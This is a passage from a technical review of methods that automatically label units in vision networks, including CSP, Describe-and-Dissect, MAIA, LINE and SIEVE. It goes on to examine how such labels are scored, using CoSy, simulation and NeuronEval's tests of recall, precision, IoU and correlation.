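To compare CSP with earlier methods, Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units in each of four sets, taken from two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP model. All methods chose from the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. An image generator then drew pictures from each chosen label. The table shows the average activation on these pictures as a percentage of the unit's highest activation in the probing dataset, with γ = 1 for CSP:

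| Units | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Linear Explanations | CSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 34.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Top-K | 53.2 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder, standard | 33.4 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 34.7 |

CSP leads in every row, though only by about a point over CLIP-Dissect in two of them. When the results are pooled over all units, its advantage over each other method is statistically significant. The comparison with SemanticLens is the most informative, because CSP adds the projection and the weighting by activation to SemanticLens.

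Adding the language model's labels to the list of candidates also raised this measure, by 8% on average when the model was given only top-activating images and by 10% when it was given both grids. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more labels to choose from, and a smaller part came from the contrast between the grids.

CSP came second on another measure, the mean correlation between a label's estimated presence in real images and the unit's activations. Linear Explanations, which uses all of a unit's activations, scored 27.6%, CSP 24.2% and CLIP-Dissect 23.7%. So CSP is better at finding something that activates a unit strongly, which its top-activating images and their partners give evidence about, but less good at predicting the unit's response to ordinary images.

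For one autoencoder feature, nearly all the top-ranked images showed spiders, and the other methods chose labels such as "spider" or "garden spider". Pictures generated from these labels barely activated the feature. CSP chose "spider web", and pictures generated from that label activated the feature strongly. One of the feature's five top-ranked images showed a web without a spider.

The projection can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the partners were other animals in similar landscapes, so CSP subtracted most of what made the vector animal-like and returned the label "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it returned "African elephant".

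### The melanoma case

Over-projection was a more serious problem in the researchers' medical test. They described 64 sparse autoencoder features of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, using a dataset of about 25,000 close-up skin images. The first list of labels contained only the dataset's eight diagnoses. GPT-5.2 then proposed more labels, because the smaller models mostly gave generic, non-medical ones.

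No suitable image generator was available, so the researchers reported only the correlation measure, with another dermatology model estimating whether each label was present. The values are percentages:

| Method | Eight diagnoses | With labels from top images | With labels from both grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
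| CSP, γ = 1 | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

With the eight diagnoses, the default version of CSP did worst of all, probably because the model represents skin images very similarly. The average similarity between the top-activating images and their partners was 0.96. At that similarity, full projection leaves only 28% of the vector's length (√(1 − 0.96²)), so small accidental differences between two photographs can determine the label. At γ = 0.5, about 56% remains.

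CSP with γ = 0.5 has the highest score in the table, but only with the contrastive candidates. It leads CLIP-Dissect by 2.4 points, and both averages have standard errors above 2 points. The results are better evidence for contrastive candidates, which gave every method its highest score, than for the projection.

For one feature, the top images showed nails, and several methods chose the label "trichoscopic close-up", a term for the imaging technique. The partner images were taken with the same technique, so it couldn't explain the activation. CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks", which is more plausible, though no dermatologists assessed it. Bouanani and colleagues say that experts would have to judge whether such labels are useful in practice.

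### Blind spots of the image–text model

All these methods can name only the differences that their image–text model represents. Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may fail on networks whose tasks require specialist knowledge, such as classifying astronomical images. Bouanani and colleagues note that CSP depends on the embedding model both to find the partners and to compute the projection.

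A score can hide a labeling error if it relies on a model similar to the one that chose the label. Suppose CLIP confuses two kinds of fungus and gives a unit the wrong name. If the scoring model confuses them too, it will find the wrong fungus in the images that activate the unit, and its estimates will correlate strongly with the unit's activations. Images generated from the label provide a somewhat more independent check, because the unit itself has to respond to them, but the generator must be able to depict what the label describes.

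Kalibhat and colleagues suggest using a medical image–text model and words from radiology reports to describe networks for chest X-rays. This would probably improve labels for diseases, but it might not help with the unit from the introduction that responds to one hospital's markings. Radiologists have little reason to mention such markings, so a model trained on their reports may never learn to represent them. An X-ray with the marking and a similar one without it would then have almost the same vector. The projection would leave mostly noise, and CSP would choose a label from that.

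The contrastive images could still be useful in that case. The unit's own activation determines which X-rays count as weakly activating, so the two sets would differ in the marking even if the image–text model can't represent it. A person comparing the sets side by side might notice the marking.

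## Methods that write a description and test it, 2024 to 2026

Contrastive methods can use only the images in the probing dataset, which may not include the one needed to settle the question, such as the empty carton. Since 2024, several methods have used image generators to make the missing images. They propose a description for a unit, generate images from it, and test whether the unit responds to them. The results help decide which label the unit gets, whereas Bouanani and colleagues used generated images to score finished labels.

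### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues built Describe-and-Dissect from existing models without training any new ones. The method finds the images that activate a unit most and adds crops of their most active regions to the probing dataset. It keeps the whole images too, because a unit may respond to an entire scene. It then picks the images with the highest average activation from this enlarged set. The captioning model BLIP captions each one, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo turns the captions into five candidate descriptions of what most of them have in common.

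The language model receives only the captions. If a unit responds to tilted horizons and the captions mention only boats and beaches, none of the candidate descriptions will mention the tilt.

To choose among the candidates, the method uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make ten pictures of each. It runs all 50 pictures through the network and ranks them by the unit's activation, with 1 as the highest. It then squares each candidate's five best ranks, averages the squares, and chooses the candidate with the lowest average. For example, if one candidate's best pictures rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 and another's rank 5 to 9, the plain averages are 6 and 7, which would favour the first. The averages of the squares are 86 and 51, which favour the second. Squaring favours candidates whose five best pictures all rank fairly high.

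The candidates then get places from 1 to 5, and the final score is

score = (5 − place) × similarity,

where similarity is CLIP's estimate of how closely the candidate's pictures resemble the unit's real top-activating images. With a similarity of 0.60, the candidate in first place scores 4 × 0.60 = 2.40. A candidate in second place with a similarity of 0.82 scores 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 and wins. The second factor keeps the label close to real images, but it can also overrule the unit's own response.

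Bai and colleagues measured how much this selection improves descriptions by asking people to rate them from 1 to 5, for 50 units in each of four layers of a ResNet-50. The average rating was 3.84 when the method used the first candidate and 3.97 with selection. It stayed at 3.54 in the earliest layer and rose by 0.11 to 0.24 in the others. One label changed from "Visual Elements" to "colorful festive settings", which is specific enough to test.

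The gain is small, but the ratings may understate it. In the team's main study, raters judged the labels by the ten top-activating images. If they did the same here, they couldn't have noticed when selection removed a label that fitted those images only by coincidence. Generated pictures are most useful for catching such labels.

### MAIA

Describe-and-Dissect tests its five candidates once. If they are all wrong, it returns one of them anyway. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, presented a system called MAIA that can try again. It is an agent, meaning a model that chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. The model is GPT-4V, which reads both text and images, and its actions are short Python programs. The programs can use these tools:

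- The network itself, which returns the unit's activation for any image and highlights the active region.
- A search for the 15 images in ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most.
- Stable Diffusion, to draw an image from a text.
- Instruct-Pix2Pix, to edit an existing image according to a written instruction.
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V, to describe highlighted regions or summarise what several images share.
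- A log for results that may be needed later.

The fresh copy has no access to the earlier experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues included it to limit confirmation bias, since a model that has already proposed "bow tie" may wrongly report bow ties in the next set of images.

MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, the project's web page, describes the process as a loop: MAIA forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises it until it can answer the question. In the published examples, MAIA compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and added antelope horns to a horse. An invented run with made-up activations shows how a full loop might go:

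| Image | How MAIA gets it | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with a bow tie | Generated | 8.2 |
| Dog without a bow tie | Generated | 0.5 |
| Child with a bow tie | Generated | 7.9 |
| The same child with a necktie | Edited | 1.1 |
| Gift box with a ribbon | Generated | 7.4 |

Suppose the images that activate the unit most all show pets in bow ties, so the first hypothesis is "pets in bow ties". The first two pictures show that a dog isn't enough to activate the unit, and the third that no dog is needed. MAIA changes the hypothesis to "bow ties" and tests which feature of them matters. Changing the child's bow tie to a necktie lowers the activation, which rules out formal clothing. The gift box picture contains no clothing but still activates the unit, so the hypothesis becomes "bows made of fabric or ribbon".

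The edited image is the most informative one in the table because a good edit changes only the object in question, while two generated pictures also differ in background, lighting and other ways. But Instruct-Pix2Pix sometimes has to generate what was behind an object, so someone should look at the result before trusting the number.

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. The invented run has both problems. It uses only one picture per condition, and it never tests a picture that could show the description "bows" to be wrong, such as a picture of a butterfly.

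### Units whose function is known

Real units have no known correct description to check against, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built synthetic units that respond to a concept they chose. They combined two existing models, Grounded DINO and SAM, which together find and outline whatever a text names. The unit's activation is the probability that the concept is present, and its active region is the outline. A synthetic unit gives MAIA the same kind of output as a real one.

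The team took the concepts from MILANNOTATIONS, the dataset of human descriptions used to train MILAN. They built three types of synthetic unit, of increasing complexity, because some real units respond to one concept and others to a combination. A complex unit might, for instance, respond to a ball only when a hand is also visible.

For each unit, the researchers compared descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and human experts who wrote programs with MAIA's tools. GPT-4 used each description to write seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. From all 42 prompts, a second copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. If a description is good, images from its best-fitting prompts should activate the unit strongly, and images from its worst-fitting prompts should barely activate it.

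MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts', both on synthetic units and on real units from three networks. The synthetic result may slightly understate MAIA's advantage over MILAN, because MILAN learned from the same collection of phrases that defined the units. The 42 prompts all come from the three descriptions, so if a unit responds to dogs and cats but every description mentions only dogs, the test may never include a cat.

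Synthetic units are also easier to describe than real ones because each is built to have a description in words. Tests on them can show that MAIA finds a function that someone could write down, but not how often real units have one.

### Cost and OpenMAIA

MAIA is expensive because every experiment requires calls to a large model. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of how people rate neuron descriptions, replaced MAIA's GPT-4V with the cheaper and more capable GPT-4o. It reports a cost of about $65 for 100 units of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. At the ResNet-50 rate, describing all 2,048 channels in that model's last block would cost about $1,300. The reported costs include repeated runs for units that received no description the first time, about 10 in the ResNet-50 and 20 in the vision transformer. These failures are due to the agent and are not evidence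 that the units lack a function.

The same study tried other vision–language models as the agent. They wrote code that didn't run, accepted only one image at a time, or lost track of the images in long prompts. So MAIA's method didn't work with just any vision–language model available at the time.

OpenMAIA, presented at a workshop in 2025, is a version of MAIA based on open-source models. Zaigrajew and colleagues group it with MAIA as a system that freely uses tools to choose, generate and edit images. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later with an open model, whereas a company may have withdrawn a proprietary one by then.

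### LINE

LINE, published in April 2026, keeps MAIA's repeated testing but uses the language model only to propose the next concept. A fixed program does the rest. LINE needs the unit's activations but not the network's weights or gradients.

LINE keeps a scoreboard of concepts. To fill it at the start, the program runs 50 real images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network. It takes the five classes with the highest average activation and adds five random ones for variety. It then scores all ten again on generated pictures, so that their scores can be compared with those of later proposals.

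In each of ten rounds, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and a list of its own earlier proposals, which it may not repeat. It writes a brief justification and a new concept of one to three words. The image generator SDXL draws five "realistic" photographs of the concept with varying camera angles and lighting. The concept's score is the unit's mean activation on these five pictures:

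score = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅) / 5.

Zaigrajew and colleagues preferred this to AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum too early. Once all pictures of dumbbells activate a unit more than every comparison image, a better concept can't score higher, so the score no longer helps the language model choose which concept to try next.

After the tenth round, LINE gives the language model the three best concepts, and the model proposes one that covers all three. LINE scores this summary the same way, then returns the highest-scoring concept on the whole scoreboard.

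### One unit in LINE

Zaigrajew and colleagues published a full record for unit 1255 in the last pooled layer of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. The starting scoreboard had "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72, "barbell" at 0.62 and "parallel bars" at 0.35. The other six concepts, which included a dog breed, a pier and chocolate sauce, scored between 0.06 and 0.27. The rounds then went as follows:

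| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | **1.46** |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The first proposal was already on the scoreboard and got the same score again because LINE uses fixed random seeds for each concept. "Flat surface" was an attempt to cover both pool tables and exercise equipment, and it failed. In round 3, with "flat surface" now forbidden, the model kept the exercise equipment, chose weights as the shared feature, and proposed "weightlifting". This scored far higher than every earlier concept, and LINE returned it as the label.

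No concept after round 3 reached even half of that score. In rounds 8 and 9, the model repeated two more of the starting concepts, presumably because the list of forbidden concepts covers only its own proposals. In the other late rounds, it proposed pieces of gym equipment in increasingly abstract terms. SDXL had trouble drawing "weighted axis", so the low score for that concept is weak evidence about what the unit responds to.

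The summary shows that the language model's reasoning can be unreliable. Its stated reason for "table-based exercise" was that weightlifting and pool both involve a table. It also ruled out "dumbbell" as a low scorer, although "dumbbell" ranked third on the whole scoreboard. The model is supposed to identify what the high scorers have that the low scorers lack, but it receives only the top three, so it had no low scorers to compare them with. The conclusion's score of 0.66 kept it from becoming the label, which supports testing every proposal.

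"Pool table" finished second, and the label doesn't explain why. Zaigrajew and colleagues themselves criticise the search for focusing on gym weights and neglecting other things that might activate the unit. The network had learned to recognise scenes, so a person might have tried a basement games room or a gym without weights, but the search tried neither in any round.

### Concepts outside the starting list

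The language model generated the winning concept for an average of 25% of the units that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, and for up to 44% in some layers or networks. The other winning concepts were ImageNet class names from the starting list. The share of generated winners depends partly on that list. When the team cut it to a random tenth of the classes, the share rose to as much as 58%, while the AUC in a test with generated images fell by at most 0.06.

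Ten rounds also aren't quite enough. In a 20-round run, the best score rose quickly for the first five or six rounds, kept rising until about round 15, and levelled off. More rounds require more pictures, which already take up 88% of the running time. LINE needs roughly six to nine minutes per unit. At the measured rate, all 2,048 units in the weightlifting unit's layer would take nearly ten days.

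### SIEVE

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, published in March, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) question whether every unit deserves a description. The methods above treat every unit as worth describing, but their method, SIEVE, begins by rejecting some. It describes units in a network's second-to-last layer.

SIEVE divides the 99th percentile of each unit's activations over the probing dataset by their median, and keeps units with a ratio above 10. A unit with a median of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of 4 has a ratio of 20, so it responds to a few images far more strongly than to a typical one. If the values are 0.8 and 3.2, the ratio is 4, and even the unit's top-activating images may not stand out for any clear reason.

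This rule can reject very selective units. In ImageNet's validation set, 500 images lie above the 99th percentile, but each class has only 50. If a unit responded to only one class, its 99th percentile would fall among images that don't activate it. The ratio would then compare two background values, so the unit could fail even if it detected its class perfectly.

For each remaining unit, SIEVE takes the 20 top-activating images, crops them to the most active region and sorts the crops into groups that look alike. It chooses the number of groups using a standard measure of how compact and well separated they are. It then uses CLIP to compare each group with a list of concepts and proposes the two that fit best on average. The list is fixed, as in CLIP-Dissect, but the grouping lets SIEVE give one unit several descriptions, such as separate labels for ships and cars when a unit responds to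 both.

An image generator draws pictures of each proposed concept, and SIEVE calculates

activation rate = share of the pictures that activate the unit above T,

where T is the level that only 1% of the probing images exceed. For one unit in a ResNet-18, CLIP proposed both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The first had an activation rate of 0.98 and the second 0.26. Both had seemed to fit the top-activating images, perhaps because curly-haired dogs often have something like a beard.

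SIEVE calculates the mean rate over all hypotheses, discards the hypotheses below it, and reports a new mean for the rest. If four hypotheses have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, discarding the last two raises the mean from 0.55 to 0.85, although the remaining two are no better than before. In a ResNet-50, this verification step raised the reported mean from 72.9% to 86.3%, and part of that rise comes simply from dropping the low rates. The higher figure covers only the labels SIEVE keeps, which matters when comparing it with a method that keeps all of its labels.

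Without the selection of units, the mean fell to 77.9%, but moving the cut-off anywhere between 4 and 12 changed the mean by less than one percentage point. The exact choice of 10 therefore matters little for this measure, and most of the units that lower the mean probably have ratios below 4.

### When generated images differ from real ones

A method that tests a description on images generated from it may reject a correct description if the generator can't draw it, as could happen with something like "weighted axis". It can also accept a wrong description if the generator adds things that usually accompany an object. For example, images generated from "snowmobile" will probably also contain snow, so a unit for snow would respond to most of them and could be wrongly described as a unit for snowmobiles.

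The same word can also produce different pictures. LINE labelled one ResNet-50 unit "organ", and the pictures LINE generated from that word strongly activated the unit. In the benchmark *CoSy*, which generates new pictures from each label, "organ" scored an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Perhaps one set of pictures showed the musical instrument and the other showed parts of the body.

Labels may also be slightly tuned to the image generator that helped choose them. LINE and *CoSy* both generate images with SDXL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to FLUX, its average AUC on *CoSy* fell from 0.95 to 0.93. The two versions did about equally well on a correlation measure that uses only real images. So the shared generator gives LINE only a small advantage on the benchmark.

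The problem is worse for networks trained on unusual images. When Ji and colleagues tested SIEVE on a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the mean activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures differed visibly from real satellite images in perspective and texture. For medical images, as in the melanoma case, a suitable generator may not exist.

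Editing real images avoids some of these problems. Zaigrajew and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a unit and had an editing model remove whatever the unit's label named. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another brought the activations of the corresponding units close to zero. A person still has to check the edited images, because in other cases the model left the object in place, changed something unrelated, or returned an image at a different resolution, which may itself have lowered the activation.

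### Peaks and ranges

Pictures generated from a description can show that it is too broad, but they are poor at showing that it is too narrow. For the pet unit from the introduction, "animal" would score badly because many pictures of animals would leave the unit inactive. But pictures of dogs would all activate it, so "dog" would get a perfect activation rate in SIEVE.

LINE is more prone to narrow descriptions because it looks for the highest mean activation. If dogs activate the unit slightly more than cats do, "dog" scores higher than "pet", and a breed that activates it even more scores higher than "dog". MAIA can avoid this, but only if its experiments include cats.

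LINE's own results show some evidence of the problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the full method with a version that just took the best of the ten starting concepts. The search raised the average AUC on *CoSy* from 0.90 to 0.95. But the correlation between the label's estimated presence in real images and the unit's activations rose only from 0.045 to 0.047, and it fell slightly in three of the six networks. The search found concepts that activate the units more strongly, but these concepts are little better at predicting how the units respond to ordinary photographs.

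Joining the three best concepts on the scoreboard with "and" raised the correlation to 0.072, which is still very low, but the increase was much larger than the one from the search itself. For the weightlifting unit, this would restore the pool table to the description but also add "dumbbell", which repeats what "weightlifting" covers. Such redundancy is one reason the team kept single labels as the default.

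### Units that words may not describe

Describe-and-Dissect and LINE return their best candidate, so a unit gets a label even if every candidate is poor. LINE labeled one unit "graduation attire", although pictures of graduation attire produced comparatively low activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to a starting list with nothing relevant to the unit, and add that the unit is hard to describe. We can't tell from a low score which of these is the main reason.

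Bai and colleagues applied Describe-and-Dissect to a network for satellite images, and about 42% of the units in one layer received labels related to fishing. Removing all of these units did not change the accuracy on any of the ten classes, to two decimal places. The units were probably always inactive. If a unit outputs zero for every image, its "top-activating" images are whichever ones the program lists first, so hundreds of such units would get the same images and the same label. The probing dataset included ImageNet, whose first class is the tench, a fish often pictured in an angler's arms. Bai and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it could easily be checked by looking at the activations.

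SIEVE's ratio would be a sensible guard against labels of this kind, but it measures how selective a unit is, not whether the network uses it. Ji and colleagues tested whether the network uses a few of the units by removing them. Removing a ResNet-50 unit that responded mainly to cats' eyes reduced accuracy chiefly on cats and their relatives. Ji and colleagues didn't report the same test for the units that SIEVE rejects. If superposition is common, some of those may carry part of a feature that is spread over many units. The network would still need such a unit, even though the unit would have no good description of its own.

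## How descriptions are scored, 2023 to 2025

Most of the methods described so far came with their own tests, such as ratings by people, similarity to human descriptions or activation on generated pictures. Results from different tests can't be compared directly, and a high score may only mean that the test was lenient. Between 2023 and 2025, several teams therefore studied the tests themselves.

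### Simulation in language models

Simulation, the test that Oikarinen and Weng used for Linear Explanations, was first used on neurons in language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a description, they gave it to a language model, which predicted the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

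Simulating a neuron over a large amount of text takes a lot of compute, so the score comes from a small sample. Half of the sample is the inputs that activate the neuron most, and the other half is random.

This kind of sample makes broad descriptions look better than they are. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text of a million words contains 100 such cases and 1,000 other uses of "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" predicts activation for all 1,100, so its correlation with the real activations over the whole text is only 0.30. In a sample of 25 words that activate the feature and 25 random words, the random half has a 98% chance of including none of the other 1,000 uses. If so, every prediction in the sample is right, and the correlation is 1.

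*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions more strictly, by checking whether each neuron activated on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. Oikarinen and colleagues think the sampling explains how descriptions with very high simulation scores could do so badly on this test.

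Huang and colleagues also treated each description as a causal claim. If a neuron represents a concept, changing its activation should change how the model handles that concept. They found little or no such effect. A description that fails this test can still be accurate about what activates the neuron, but it does little to explain the model's answers.

In OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title, Leike, Wu and colleagues also warned that the descriptions only capture a correlation. Even a description with a high score could therefore do very poorly on texts unlike those used to test it.

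### Generated images in CoSy

The benchmark *CoSy*, by Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, tests descriptions of vision units on generated images. It has three steps:

1. The image generator SDXL draws 50 pictures from the description, with a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset it was trained on. If the unit has an activation map, CoSy averages it.
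3. CoSy compares the two groups of activations.

It compares them with two scores. One is INVERT's AUC, with the generated pictures counted as having the concept and the control photographs as lacking it. The other is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

MAD = (mean activation on generated pictures − mean activation on control photographs) / standard deviation on control photographs.

Suppose a unit's activations on the control photographs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the pictures for one description have a mean activation of 3 and those for another have a mean of 4, the MADs are 4 and 6. The AUC may be at its maximum of 1 for both.

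Kopf and colleagues checked whether generated pictures are a fair substitute for photographs. For 50 ImageNet classes, they used CLIP to measure how similar the generated images were to real ones. The close-up prompt gave the highest similarity, 0.72, while "a painting of" gave 0.64. For scenes, "photo of" worked better than the close-up prompt. In four classifiers, the output units responded slightly more to generated pictures of their class than to real ones, but the two ranges of activations overlapped a lot.

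"CoSy: Evaluating Textual Explanations of Neurons" compared the scores of each output unit's true class name with those of randomly chosen names. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for true names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random ones. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for true names and close to zero for random ones. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct description from an arbitrary one. But the AUC for random names had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so an AUC of 0.7 for a single unit is only weak evidence that its description fits.

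This check is also easy to pass, because a random class name usually has nothing to do with the unit, while description methods' mistakes are often close to the truth, like "dog" for the pet unit from the introduction.

Abstract descriptions such as "white areas" may be hard for the generator to draw, like "weighted axis" in LINE. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good description should be easy for people to understand, so a low score partly reflects a real fault in the description. Their argument is convincing for "similar patterns", but less so for "white areas", which anyone can recognise in a photograph.

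### Recall, precision, IoU and correlation

Oikarinen and colleagues brought CoSy, simulation and most other tests into one framework, NeuronEval, which covers 18 scores from 19 studies. All of these tests use one list of the unit's activation for each image and another that records whether each image contains the described concept. The score measures how well the two lists match. Researchers can therefore compare different scores on the same units, images and labels.

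Four of the scores are enough to show the main differences. The first three treat each image as either active or inactive:

- Recall is the share of active images that contain the concept.
- Precision is the share of images with the concept that are active.
- IoU is Network Dissection's score, counted in images instead of pixels.
- Correlation uses the full activation values. For activations a and concept values c, it is the average of (a − mean of a)·(c − mean of c), divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

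Researchers use the names "recall" and "precision" in opposite ways, which can be confusing. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activations, so recall is the share of real activations that the description accounts for. Others treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names, and Yan and colleagues follow this usage.

In the pet unit example, the six photographs show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the dogs and the cat. Oikarinen and colleagues give the first three scores for each description, and the correlations follow from the same photographs:

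| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU and correlation single out "pet". The correlation for "animal" is undefined because all six photographs show animals, so the concept values don't vary.

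When people look at a unit's top-activating images and judge whether a description fits, they measure only recall, or something close to it. This applies to the ratings of Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect covered in earlier sections. Such ratings are popular because they take little work. If a unit is active on 0.2% of 50,000 images, raters have to look at 100 images to measure recall, but at all 50,000 to measure IoU or correlation.

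### Making correct descriptions worse on purpose

If someone makes a correct description worse, its score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues base two tests on this idea. In the missing labels test, they remove the concept label from a random half of the images that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add the label to random other images until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad.

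To pass, a score has to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests, by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers ran the tests on units from vision and language models, and on simulated units whose activations match a concept exactly. Only five of the 18 scores clearly passed:

| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1, AUPRC |
| Failed the missing labels test | Precision, MAD, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy |
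| Failed the extra labels test | Recall, AUC, balanced accuracy, correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation on all images or on top-and-random samples |
| Inconclusive | WPMI, inverse AUPRC |

F1 combines recall and precision and equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. INVERT and CoSy call inverse AUC simply "AUC". NeuronEval uses "AUC" for a different score, which measures whether active images have higher concept values than inactive ones.

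Random deletions are artificial mistakes, since someone who writes "dog" instead of "pet" misses all the cats and none of the dogs. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier, using real narrower and broader categories from WordNet. The same five scores passed. Balanced accuracy detected the broader category for 65% of units, up from none in the random version but still far below the 90% needed to pass.

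Cosine similarity passed, but it is sensitive to adding the same amount to all of a unit's activations. This shift doesn't change the unit's role in the network, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting a constant. Yet when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to all activations in a network for bird photographs, cosine similarity lost almost all its ability to identify the units' concepts. Correlation is unaffected by the shift because it is cosine similarity computed after subtracting the mean from both lists.

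### Why rare concepts cause problems

Suppose a probing dataset has 50,000 images, 50 of which contain a concept, and a unit has an activation of 1 on exactly those 50 and 0 on the rest. The missing labels test leaves 25 labelled images, and the extra labels test produces 100. The scores then change as follows:

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
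| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes because more than 49,900 images neither activate the unit nor have the label, and these always count as correct. Inverse AUC also barely changes when labels are missing. The 25 images that lost their label still activate the unit, but they are now among 49,975 images without the label, so they appear in very few of the pairs. IoU's denominator leaves out images that are inactive and unlabelled, so its values in the table don't depend on how rare the concept is.

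Scores differ much less on common concepts. If half of all images contained the concept, deleting half of its labels would lower accuracy from 1 to 0.75. Oikarinen and colleagues found that more scores passed on the bird photographs, where every concept appears in at least 5% of the images. But each ImageNet class covers only 0.1% of the images, and sparse autoencoders are trained to have features that activate rarely. Researchers usually don't know in advance how rare a unit's concept will be, so they need a score that works for both rare and common concepts.

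### Units with known concepts

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose concepts are known, such as the output units of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept, then checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They summarised each ranking with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives about 0.

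The first column of results is an average over ten combinations of networks, datasets and label sources. The second and third columns are for one ImageNet classifier. The second uses only the classifier's 1,000 classes, and the third adds 400 units and concepts for broader categories.

| Score | Average | Classes only | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
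| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| IoU or F1 | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 |
| MAD | 0.695 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random samples | 0.661 | 0.999 | 0.437 |

Nearly every scoring method appears to work very well when the candidate descriptions are only the 1,000 classes. No class contains another, so no candidate is right but too broad. Once the broader categories are added, recall almost stops working, because a unit for one breed of dog gets the same recall for "dog" and "animal" as for the breed itself. MAD probably fails because it can't rule out descriptions that are too narrow, since a unit for all animals can score as highly with one kind of animal as with the correct category.

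This comparison favours correlation, especially when measured over all images. On top-and-random samples, the average fell from 0.877 to 0.661. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers can still sample active images more often if they correct for it by giving each image a weight that reflects how likely it was to be chosen. In the "stop" example, each random word would represent many thousands of others. The correction can't restore uses of "stop" that the sample misses, so the sample also has to be large enough to include some.

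This ranking, like the tests of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, uses output units, which may not be typical of hidden ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore trust it less than the results of the missing and extra labels tests, which also hold for hidden units and have a mathematical explanation.

### Why generated images favour narrow descriptions

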